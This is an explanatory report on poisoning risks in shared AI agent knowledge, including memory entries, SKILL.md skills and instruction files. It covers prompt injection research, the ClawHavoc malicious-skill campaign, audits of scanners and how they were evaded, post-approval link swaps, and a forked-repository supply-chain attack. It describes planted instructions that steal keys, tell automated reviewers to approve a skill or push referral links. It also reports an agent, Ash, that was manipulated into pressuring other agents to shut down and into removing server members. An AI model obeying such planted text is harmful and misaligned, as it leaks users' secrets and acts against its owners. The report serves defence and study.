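# Trust and poisoning risks when AI agents share learned knowledge

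## How AI agents pass on what they have learned

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as file access, a command line or messaging, to carry out a task. The surrounding software sends the model a text containing the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the task is done. This growing text is the model's working context. Apart from this context, the model has only its weights, the numbers set during training, which don't change in ordinary use. An agent that spent an hour working around a badly documented service therefore has to start from scratch the next day unless the lesson was written down.

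Agent software increasingly records lessons for other agents to read. Wilson (2026) makes the case for this in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a proposal for Mozilla.ai's public knowledge base cq, complaining that agents everywhere repeatedly run into the same failures and spend resources on the same solutions. But sharing also spreads mistakes and anything an outsider tricks an agent into writing. Poisoning means putting false or harmful content into something an agent or model will later learn from or retrieve.

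### The forms that learning takes

The simplest way for an agent to pass on what it has learned is to send a message that another agent reads in its current session. Researchers who study spread between agents measure it in hops, where a hop is one transmission from an affected agent to a previously unaffected one.

A memory entry is a piece of text that an agent stores and later retrieves into its working context. *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems* (Torra and Bras-Amorós, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory (the current conversation), episodic memory (logs of past interactions) and semantic memory (settled factual knowledge, such as a medical database). A shared store is any memory, skill library or knowledge base that more than one agent reads.

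A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file named SKILL.md with optional scripts, that an agent loads and follows on later tasks. Skills are easy to move between agent platforms because many use the same format. Wilson counts more than 30 platforms that supported it by March 2026. Users can install skills written by strangers from public marketplaces, such as the one for the agent software OpenClaw.

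Instruction files are more privileged. At the start of each session, the agent software loads a file such as SOUL.md or AGENTS.md into the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank a user's messages. Every sentence in the file therefore reaches the model in every session, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

Finally, a developer can train a model on what agents have produced, which stores the lesson in the model's weights and makes it much harder to correct. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that an auditor can compare a text summary with its sources, but not a matrix of weights.

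### One note on its way from agent to agent

Wilson's proposal contains a harmless sample note about the payment service Stripe. When a client sends too many requests, web services normally refuse them with the status code 429. According to the note, Stripe instead returns code 200, which means success, and puts the error in the body of the reply. A program that checks only the code would mistake the refusal for a success, so the note's advice is to check the body first.

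The note illustrates a file format and shouldn't be taken as a fact about Stripe. Its record lists 847 confirmations and an approval in January 2025, but Mozilla.ai started building the system in March 2026, according to its announcement, *cq*, so the figures are evidently sample data. An agent that retrieved the note would have no reason to suspect this unless something compared the dates.

Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory into six phases. A shared note would usually pass through them in this order: writing, storing, sharing, retrieving, acting and removing.

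An agent connecting a shop to Stripe gets an unexpected response code, works out a cause and records it in a note. The note depends on the agent's interpretation, which could be wrong. For example, a proxy server inside the company, rather than Stripe, may have changed the code. The agent's interpretation also depends on what else it saw while working. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which a manipulated web page that the agent visits during normal browsing influences what it stores, without the attacker ever communicating with the agent.

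**Storing.** The software files the note, and often shortens it or merges it with others. Users rely on the store to keep the text intact and on the summariser to keep the meaning. Torra and Bras-Amorós recommend hashes and signatures to protect the text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and a signature ties the text to its author. Neither helps if the author was wrong, or if an authorised summariser drops the words "when rate-limited". Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim with more confidence than the user had.

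**Sharing.** The note moves from a private store to one that a team, a company or the public reads. The new readers depend on whoever approved it and on the contributor being who they claim to be. They also depend on the note being true outside the setting where the agent learned it, which is easy to overlook. If the proxy server caused the problem, the note is a useful warning within that company but false elsewhere.

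**Retrieving.** Weeks later, a second agent gets a payment task and searches the store. The search ranks entries by shared words or similar meaning, so a false note about Stripe can rank as high as a true one. The entry then goes into the second agent's context, usually without the logs needed to check it.

**Acting.** The agent writes code that checks the body of the reply. At this step the system relies on the model to weigh the note properly, as information about one service. That reliance is risky. Lin and colleagues report work in which a retrieved memory, when prominent enough, overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs.

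### Why a model mixes up information and instruction

The problem at the last step comes from how a language model processes text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it by comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the form's content to the database in a way that never lets it count as a command. A language model has no separate channel for such content. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

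This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's model to approve them for interview.

Developers label the parts of the context, marking some text as the user's and some as the output of a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much these labels affect the way a model represents text. The researchers put identical web text under different labels, trained simple classifiers to recognise each label from the model's internal activity, and then applied the classifiers to a real conversation. In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with the correct labels, 83 percent with no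 labels, and 85 percent with everything labelled as the user's words. The model's internal activity therefore reflected the style of these passages much more than their labels. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this role confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

Models can mistake text they are working on for instructions even when no attacker is involved. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, planted three innocent remarks, such as "revise this paragraph", in documents that models had to translate or edit. A model passed only if it did the task and ignored all three. Within the Qwen3 family, without step-by-step reasoning, the average pass rate fell from about 66 percent for the smallest model to 38 percent for the largest. Reasoning helped the largest model, so size alone does not determine the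 outcome, but greater capability did not solve the problem.

In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) studied the reverse error. They gave 20 models a text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual comment from the user, and measured how often the comment's content ended up in the edited text. The rates ranged from 7.7 to 66.7 percent. Putting explicit markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19 to 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32 to 11.7 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. This is the more practical finding for a shared store, because whoever builds the store can add markers.

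Could better training remove the problem altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot, at least not with a guarantee. Suppose a piece of text is equally likely to be trusted or untrusted, and a classifier must guess which from the model's internal representation of it. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

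½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of the two kinds of text differ. It runs from 0, when they have the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap. At 0.98, the best possible classifier still errs once in a hundred cases.

Some overlap is certain at the model's input, since the word "the" gets the same vector in a command as in a web page. Pant and colleagues assume overlap in the deeper layers, where context has changed each vector, but do not prove it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible. The theorem excludes only perfect separation, so the error rate must be above zero but can still be very small. The theorem also does not cover systems in which a separate program, outside the model, decides which tool calls and memory writes to allow.

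In practice, prompt injections now succeed less often. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. They never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 held up well against injections typed straight into the chat, but less well against those arriving through tools and outside content, as a shared note would. Each agent that reads the note also gives the attack another chance to succeed, so even a low success rate per reading can add up.

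Warning labels reduce contamination but do not eliminate it. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes controlled tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored context came from another agent reduced one type of contamination from 88.8 to 33.3 percent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

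### Three kinds of harm

The payment note can go wrong in three ways that call for different checks.

Shared knowledge can contain a **false claim**, such as that code 200 from the payment service always means the customer has paid. A shop that relied on this claim would ship goods even when payments had been refused. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none, and the wording could be the same whether the claim was an honest mistake, an outdated observation or a deliberate lie. Only a test against the payment service would show that the claim is false.

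Shared knowledge can contain an **injected instruction**. For example, someone could add a request to a note about Stripe to send a shop's payment keys to an outside address for verification. The facts about Stripe may all be correct, and the harm occurs only if a model treats the added request as an order.

It can also carry a **loosened constraint**, a safety rule that has been dropped or overridden. Suppose the shop requires its agents to ask a person before they repeat a failed charge. One agent summarizes its work for the next and writes "on error, retry the charge", leaving out the rule. The next agent retries without asking, and a customer pays twice. AAIF warns of this sort of compacted summary. This can happen without an attacker or a false statement, and a reviewer who sees only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

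### Two older problems

Researchers knew about data poisoning long before agents had memories. An attacker slips examples into a model's training data so that the model learns something wrong, often only in response to a trigger, a word or pattern that the attacker chooses. An early collective form of the problem arose in federated learning, a method from the 2010s in which many phones or hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own data. They send only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them and sends everyone the result. Because the data stay private, the server cannot inspect them, and a dishonest participant can submit a doctored update that reaches all the others in the next round. Averaging over a hundred equal participants cuts the update's effect to a hundredth, but the attacker can make it a hundred times larger unless the server limits its size.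 Torra and Bras-Amorós note that this is related to memory poisoning, where the attacker changes what an agent has stored. The attack they formalise also uses a trigger, and the added entries cause a harmful action only when a query contains it. People can read shared notes, unlike weight updates, but no averaging dilutes the notes, so a single entry can be enough to cause harm.

The other precedent is the software supply-chain attack. Programmers build on packages that strangers maintain, and an attacker who compromises one package reaches everyone who installs it. Agent Community (2026), a newsletter, summarises the security firm SafeDep's analysis of a recent case, in which a poisoned release of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many AI providers, targeted AI access keys, SSH credentials and browser passwords on the servers running it. AAIF argues that agent memory is coming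 to resemble such a supply chain, with producers, versions, dependencies and consumers. The comparison fits skills best, because they can include scripts that run like any other program. It fits plain notes less well, because they take effect through a model's interpretation and give a code scanner little to examine.

Software developers responded to similar risks with practices that also apply to agents. Provenance is the record of who or what produced a piece of knowledge, from which sources, and when. An attestation makes part of that record checkable. It is a statement that a named party made or verified an item, or that a stated process produced it. Snapshot import means copying one fixed version of an item and checking its hash, instead of following a source that can change. Quarantine means keeping new or suspect knowledge where it can be tested but cannot yet influence ordinary work.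 For example, the payment note could stay in quarantine until someone had sent too many requests to a test account and checked the code that came back.

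## Malicious skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace

OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, it can run shell commands, change files and make network requests. ClawHub is its public marketplace for skills. OpenClaw grew rapidly in early 2026, gaining more than 141,000 stars on GitHub according to *ClawdPwned*, an ICLR 2026 paper, and malware followed almost immediately.

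### From upload to execution

At the start of February 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. Snyk (2026), which sells security scanning, noted that ClawHub required no code signing or security review. Uploads rose from fewer than 50 a day in mid-January to more than 500 a day in early February.

By May the marketplace offered about 64,000 skills, so an agent or its user had to search for the right one. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, modelled ClawHub's ranking as a sum of three parts:

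score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The first part compares the words of the query with those of the skill, and the second compares numerical representations of the two texts. The third uses the logarithm of the download count, so early downloads count most. Going from 0 to 9 downloads raises the score as much as going from 9 to 99. A publisher who can fake a few downloads for a new skill can therefore raise its score a lot.

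The agent at first sees only each skill's name and short description, and opens the full file when the task seems to need it. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes how agent software typically inserts skill instructions into the system prompt. The skill then has all the agent's permissions. For OpenClaw, Snyk lists access to the shell, the user's files, stored passwords and keys, email and chat accounts, and memory that persists between sessions.

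Unlike the note about Stripe, which was supposed to be information, a skill consists of instructions that the user installed for the agent to follow. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could therefore carry out a malicious skill. To avoid this, it would have to detect that a particular instruction harms the user.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security company Koi began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, Koi reported on 1 February that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on the site were malicious, and linked 335 of them to one campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. The skills looked ordinary, but each required the user to first run a script or download a "prerequisite", which was the malware.

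*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the malicious skills stole language model access keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from macOS and Windows machines. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. By 5 February a second security team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, including 677 to a single account. No marketplace tied publications to verified identities, so nothing distinguished the twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers in advance.

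A few accounts uploaded nearly all of the malicious skills. In an early count, OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* lists 386 malicious skills from seven accounts, one of which uploaded 354. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* describes attackers cloning skills and republishing them under slightly different names, so counts of malicious skills from this period consist largely of copies.

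### What the audits counted

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from well under 1 percent to almost 20 percent. Most come from companies that sell protection, which have a reason to emphasize the larger number in their headlines. But much of the disagreement comes from auditors examining different collections of skills and counting different things.

Koi examined every skill on ClawHub. Snyk ran its own scanner on skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh, and had people review hundreds of them. *ClawdPwned* compares skills with a standard list of ten security risks in software built on language models. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports a much larger survey by the antivirus company ESET. VirusTotal, which runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, analysed skills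 that had been submitted to it, as its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) explains.

*SkillProbe* (2026) summarises two surveys by Liu and colleagues. The first searched for 14 vulnerability patterns. The second ran suspicious skills in a sandbox, a sealed environment that contains any damage, to see how they behaved.

| Audit | Skills examined | Count | What the count means |
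|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, via VPNCentral | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | malicious |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) | any security flaw |
| | | 534 (13.4%) | at least one critical flaw |
| | | 76 (1.9%) | malicious, confirmed by a person |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | likely malicious |
| Liu and colleagues, first survey | 31,132 | 26.1% | at least one vulnerability |
| Liu and colleagues, second survey | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | malicious, confirmed by behaviour |
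| ESET, via Expert Insights | about 900,000 | about 25,000 (2.8%) | suspicious |
| | | over 3,000 (0.3%) | directly malicious |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 | 6,637 (18.5%) | malicious |

A flawed skill may contain only an honest mistake, such as a private access key that the author forgot to delete before publishing. Snyk found exposed secrets of this kind in 10.9 percent of ClawHub's skills. A suspicious skill does something that malware also does, such as downloading a program, but many useful skills have to do that too. Calling a skill malicious requires judging what it is for, which usually takes a person or a test run. In the second survey by Liu and colleagues, static analysis (inspecting the files without running them) flagged 4,287 candidates, and only about one in 27 was confirmed as malicious.

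Snyk mixes up the categories in its headline by reporting "1467 malicious payloads", although it confirms only 76 in the text. *SoK* (2026), an academic overview of agent skills, repeats the error by giving ClawHub a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8 percent, about nineteen times the confirmed share.

Koi and *ClawdPwned* examined collections of similar size, but the share of skills Koi found malicious is six times as high. Most of that gap could come from one uploader's hundreds of near-identical skills, which may have been online for only one of the two counts. The two also defined "malicious" differently. One skill on the *ClawdPwned* list lets its user manipulate Reddit votes with many accounts, which harms other people but not the person who installed it. The paper's finer percentages deserve caution. It puts one type of attack at 92.4 percent of malicious skills, but no whole number out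 of 49 gives that figure (45 would be 91.8 percent and 46 would be 93.9), so the percentages must be based on some other total.

VirusTotal's figure of 18.5 percent is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Its skills came from many places besides ClawHub and are not a random sample of any marketplace, so the figure does not estimate a user's chance of picking a malicious skill. The 0.16 percent from Liu and colleagues is better founded but probably too low, because sandbox testing can confirm only skills that misbehave during the test. The true share is plausibly around 1 percent or lower in ordinary times, though it was much higher on ClawHub in early February.

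Even a correct figure for the share of malicious skills would be a poor guide to how many people installed one. *After the Party* (2026), a study of three snapshots of ClawHub between March and July 2026, found that downloads remained highly concentrated on a few skills while the number of skills nearly doubled. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether the malicious skills are among the popular ones. The ClawHavoc attackers faked download counts, which would otherwise be the natural measure of installs.

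### Scanning prose with tools made for code

OpenClaw responded within days by scanning skills with VirusTotal. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the procedure. ClawHub computes a hash of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database of known files. If there is no match, it uploads the whole package, and a language-model tool called Code Insight assesses what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills every day in case they have changed since approval. OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet".

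Antivirus engines recognise known malicious files and web addresses, and static analysis looks for suspicious patterns such as code that reads passwords. Both work well when the harm is in a program. But VirusTotal found that 62 percent of the malicious skills it analysed in 2026 contained no malicious code and instead had a harmful plain-language instruction in their documentation.

Two of its samples contain little for a code scanner to find, because the harm depends on facts outside the file. A skill for sending sales emails told the agent to send a blind copy of every message, along with a research spreadsheet, to an outside address. A skill for looking up World Health Organization statistics told the agent always to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. The first instruction would be normal if the address belonged to the user's own company, and recognizing the second as false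 requires knowledge of malaria in Nigeria.

Snyk reported in February that all of its confirmed malicious skills contained malicious code, which seems to contradict VirusTotal's 62 percent. Part of the difference is probably that Snyk counted commands written into the instructions as code. Attackers had also begun to adapt by hosting malware where ClawHub did not scan. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills, published from two accounts, that contained only persuasive text. They sent users to a convincing fake OpenClaw download page, which hosted the malware.

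Reading a skill's files before installing it can still help. VirusTotal found the harmful instruction hidden from human view in only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills. In most of the others, the instruction was visible to anyone who read the files, though it was often worded to look routine. For the hidden cases, VirusTotal recommends checking the raw file instead of the formatted page and stripping out invisible characters before any automated scan.

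ClawHub uses a language model called ClawScan to read skills and judge whether their instructions, installation steps and requests for passwords fit their stated purpose. Like any model that reads untrusted text, ClawScan can be manipulated by instructions in that text. One skill in VirusTotal's collection contained a note to automated reviewers that claimed the skill had passed an audit and told them to mark it safe.

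*After the Party* provides the best available measurement of how well the scanners work. It compared their verdicts with a reference set of adjudicated cases and found that the share of bad skills flagged ranged from about 22 percent for the weakest scanner to 61 percent for the strongest. A majority vote among the scanners was also unreliable. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) helps explain why. Static analysis, VirusTotal and a third tool, SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, each look for different problems, so a skill with only one kind of problem can pass the vote because most scanners don't flag it.

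### Five skills that got through

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the new scanning had missed. Unit 42 has a commercial interest in such findings and is not independent of Koi, whose software it lists among the products that protect Palo Alto's customers. But it published file hashes and addresses that others can check.

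Two of the five skills appeared on 17 May, posing as assistants for TradingView, a site for financial charts. Both had a prerequisite that led users to a page with a command that installed a password stealer. More than 300 of the original ClawHavoc skills had the same structure, which Koi had described three and a half months earlier. ClawHub's audit still passed one of the two and gave no verdict on the other. This case counts most heavily against the scanning because the attackers had changed little except the malware and the server it came from.

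In the third skill, the attacker had inflated a file beyond the size that many scanners will process. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. That delay is harder to excuse than the scanners' failure to detect the skill.

The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations after the skill's approval. The other skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents, and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the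 agents' activity for real demand.

Unit 42 calls the token scheme fraud, which seems right. The referral links are more debatable, since many websites earn money the same way. But the skill is deceptive because users asking their own agent for advice have no reason to expect that a stranger is paid for the answer, and malware scanners have no rule for detecting this kind of deception.

### How wording affects search, choice and review

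An attacker who gets a skill past the scanner still needs an agent to pick it. Saha and colleagues tested all three steps (search, choice and review) with 100 popular ClawHub skills for email, travel, tax, health and writing prompts. They changed only the text of SKILL.md, not the programs.

To influence search rankings, they added a short string of text, optimised by computer to bring the file closer to a likely query. When the ranking used only similarity of meaning, measured with an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86 percent of cases. It reached the top ten among the leading skills in its category 80 percent of the time. Under the ClawHub-style formula, with an average number of downloads, it still beat the baseline in 74 percent of cases. Against other new skills, a skill with no downloads won 94 percent of the time at launch. An hour later,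 when download counts had begun to matter, it won 40 percent of the time, so popularity offers some protection if it is real.

In a test of skill selection, agents chose between two skills that did exactly the same thing, but one had an extra sentence in its description. Across four models, with 2,000 trials each, agents chose the one with the extra sentence 77.6 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. Exaggerated claims of ability and assertive wording worked best, but claims that the skill was secure or actively maintained also helped. These sentences contained nothing harmful for a security scanner to detect. Honest publishers have the same incentive to add them, which would make descriptions less informative.

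For the third test, Saha and colleagues built a local copy of ClawHub's review, with a static scanner, a language-model reviewer and VirusTotal. They took 47 skills that had passed all three checks and inserted one harmful instruction at a time, producing 94 malicious versions. When the instruction was blunt, the review passed none of the versions as clean and labelled 68 percent malicious. It labelled the other 32 percent or so suspicious, and ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available with a warning.

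The results depended heavily on how the instruction was disguised. The review still blocked 63.5 percent of the versions that told the reviewer model to approve the skill. When the instruction was rewritten in the language of routine office work, 74 percent of versions escaped a block. The review did worst when the instruction was in a part of the file that the software never passed to the reviewer model. It blocked none of those versions and declared 87 percent clean.

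The marketplace can easily fix that last failure by having the model review the whole file in pieces, but the paraphrased instructions are a harder problem. Saha and colleagues also recommend treating suspicious verdicts more strictly, but a rule that blocked everything suspicious might remove a good part of what people use. Only 47 of the 100 popular skills they started with were both in English and free of any warning. *After the Party* reports tens of thousands of skills with signs that they run shell commands and access the network, far more than a team of human reviewers could work through. The experiment is also limited because Saha and colleagues ran the review on their own machines, and ClawHub has since changed its procedures.

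### Where the responses stand

ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June 2026 to help screen its skills. According to Unit 42, NVIDIA's tool will analyse every skill, and ClawHub and NVIDIA will also document what each one does. *ClawHub Security Signals* describes a checkpoint before publication with four steps: scanning, evaluation, a descriptive card and a signature. The signature was still only a proposal in June. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and do not block a skill by themselves.

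Malicious skills are usually removed once somebody reports them. OpenClaw deleted all five skills that Unit 42 reported and banned the accounts behind them, and 147 of the 157 malicious skills in the second survey by Liu and colleagues disappeared after the researchers disclosed them. New cases keep appearing. In November, Pogorelec (2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

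Anthropic created the Agent Skills file format, published it as an open specification in 2025, and transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. The specification covers what a skill package contains and how an agent loads it, a little at a time. Each marketplace still decides who may publish a skill and what checks it must pass, so the transfer does not by itself make ClawHub safer. But it gives the many platforms that use the format one place to agree on additions, such as a standard way to sign a skill.

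Deleting a skill from ClawHub does not undo what it has done on a user's computer. Some of the early malicious skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker after the user removed the skill. Others wrote to the agent's memory or to instruction files such as SOUL.md. Snyk therefore advises anyone who has installed a suspect skill to inspect those files for unauthorised changes and to replace any passwords and keys the skill could have reached.

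## Skills that changed after they were approved

A scan covers a skill's files as they are on the day of the scan. If those files send the agent to a web page, whoever controls the page can change it later. The financial skill that Unit 42 found on ClawHub used such a page to keep its product recommendations up to date. In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed how an attacker could take over agents by changing a linked page, and in July a real attacker did something similar by changing the skill files themselves.

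### AIR's landing-page skill

AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the skill's text. The first phase had the agent consult the documentation for Stitch's software kit, treat it as "the ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. The documentation links, at the end of the file, led to a domain with Stitch in its name that belonged to AIR, not Google. Only this address was wrong. As Hoppe points out, an honest author writing for a new and fast-changing tool could have given the same instructions.

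The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR made the skill look trustworthy. The firm submitted it to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The skill was accepted after a few days, so it appeared under the repository's star count. An Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers then brought in users.

At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR swapped the page for one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent had permission to do. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that every scanner it tried marked the skill safe.

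### What others could confirm

Outsiders can check most of the method. The skill was still online when Hoppe read it in September, and one scanner's verdicts are public. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) rated an earlier copy safe on 23 April and mistook AIR's look-alike address for "the vendor's domain". On 2 May, Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the skill safe again, noting that it installed a software kit but not questioning who owned the installation instructions. According to The Hacker News, another security company, Trail of Bits, had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on the marketplace skills.sh three weeks before AIR's report.

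The claim about "every scanner" covers only the ones AIR tested. ClawHub's own scanner did better on a skill with almost the same workflow, as ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) shows. On 19 April, the scanner marked that skill suspicious because the agent might install software from a source the publisher had not declared, and it advised users to verify where the kit came from. There is no evidence that AIR published that skill, but following the same advice for brand-landingpage would have exposed its false address. Snyk's scanner also has a warning for a "runtime URL that controls agent", which skills.sh displays for a different Stitch skill. Scanners can therefore detect that a skill depends on an outside page, but they cannot detect what that page will contain later.

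The evidence for the figure of 26,000 is weaker. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists 27,500 installs, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists 30,624, both without a date. These counts make 26,000 believable as a number of installs, but AIR says it counted agents by the email addresses that came back. That number should be well below the number of installs, because some people install a skill and never use it while others install it twice. Perhaps AIR's count is so high because many users got the skill directly from GitHub. Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure or the corporate accounts, and AIR has a commercial interest in the findings, since its report ends with a pitch for its own managed skill marketplace.

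An attacker can exploit a skill someone else wrote, without editing it, by taking over a link it relies on. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, says in *Partnering with Air* that AIR found 925 live skills relying on dead links, registered the links itself and took control of about 134,000 agents. These are again AIR's own figures, but there is separate evidence of real abuse. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security company Manifold found skills citing addresses that were meant only as examples but now sent some visitors to scams, though nobody had edited the skills.

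It is unclear how many skills have this weakness. PromptArmor's *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* examined 1,046,413 distinct skills and found an outside package or address in 52.1 percent. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such risks, and its count includes addresses that an agent may never need to open. SiliconANGLE reports a narrower count by AIR, which found more than 17,800 public add-ons that drew instructions from unverified outside sources.

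### Harmless copies that later turned malicious

In August 2026, *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the security company Zenity Labs, described an attack in which the skill files themselves changed. The report traces it to a GitHub account that on 2 July copied the entire public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, under a nearly identical name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

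On 11 July the attacker put a malicious setup guide into seven places in the repository. The guide contained instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program looked in 127 places for passwords, access keys and similar secrets, and sent back what it found. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and agents were supposed to open the guide only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills linked to another skill that contained the guide, so a reviewer who read only the first skill would have found no harmful command.

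The family's install counters totaled more than 1.7 million by 2 August. Six of the skills had a total of 46,600 installs on 11 July, so most of the installs probably came after the change. Zenity stresses that the counters do not measure unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Many of the skills referred to one another, and an agent that installed one did not necessarily open the setup guide. One copy had thousands of installs when it was only three days old, which is odd. Some of these installs may be fake, as the ClawHavoc attackers' download counts were.

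The same attacker uploaded password stealers to PyPI, the main public store for Python packages, on 13 and 20 July. Other researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks, and Zenity found them only because it was collecting material for a conference talk. Part of the difference is that more people watch PyPI. Each new PyPI release also arrives as a separate numbered package, which gives scanners something new to check. On skills.sh, the Paperclip skills kept their names and install counts when their content changed.

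Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found hundreds of empty package names, which it believes attackers are keeping for later. These packages would pass any scan for malicious content while they are empty.

### A constitution that its co-author could edit

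The same thing can happen to an agent's memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers try to manipulate OpenClaw agents on a private Discord server for two weeks in February 2026. One of them, Negev, persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a "constitution" for running the server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, and Negev could edit it at any time, although he was not Ash's owner.

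Negev later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in special ways. On one of these, the Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, so it sent another agent manipulative emails. Negev also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. Ash also passed the link on to other agents without being asked.

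Negev had to remind Ash to read the constitution, and Ash refused about half the time. He then reworded the entry, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, until it complied. An attacker who can edit a linked document can keep trying new wording without changing the link in the agent's memory.

The case involved one agent running on the open model Kimi K2.5, and the researchers had deliberately ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from its agents. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

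### The same fault in ordinary software

Programmers encountered this problem in 2018 with event-stream, a small package that many JavaScript programs relied on. Its author had lost interest and handed it over to a volunteer. In September the volunteer released version 3.3.6, which required another package, flatmap-stream. That package was harmless until October, when a new version included hidden code for stealing bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet.

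Event-stream 3.3.6 accepted any compatible later version of flatmap-stream. A programmer who checked both packages in September and did a fresh install of event-stream 3.3.6 in late October could therefore get the malicious code, even though event-stream's version number had not changed. The theft became known only in November.

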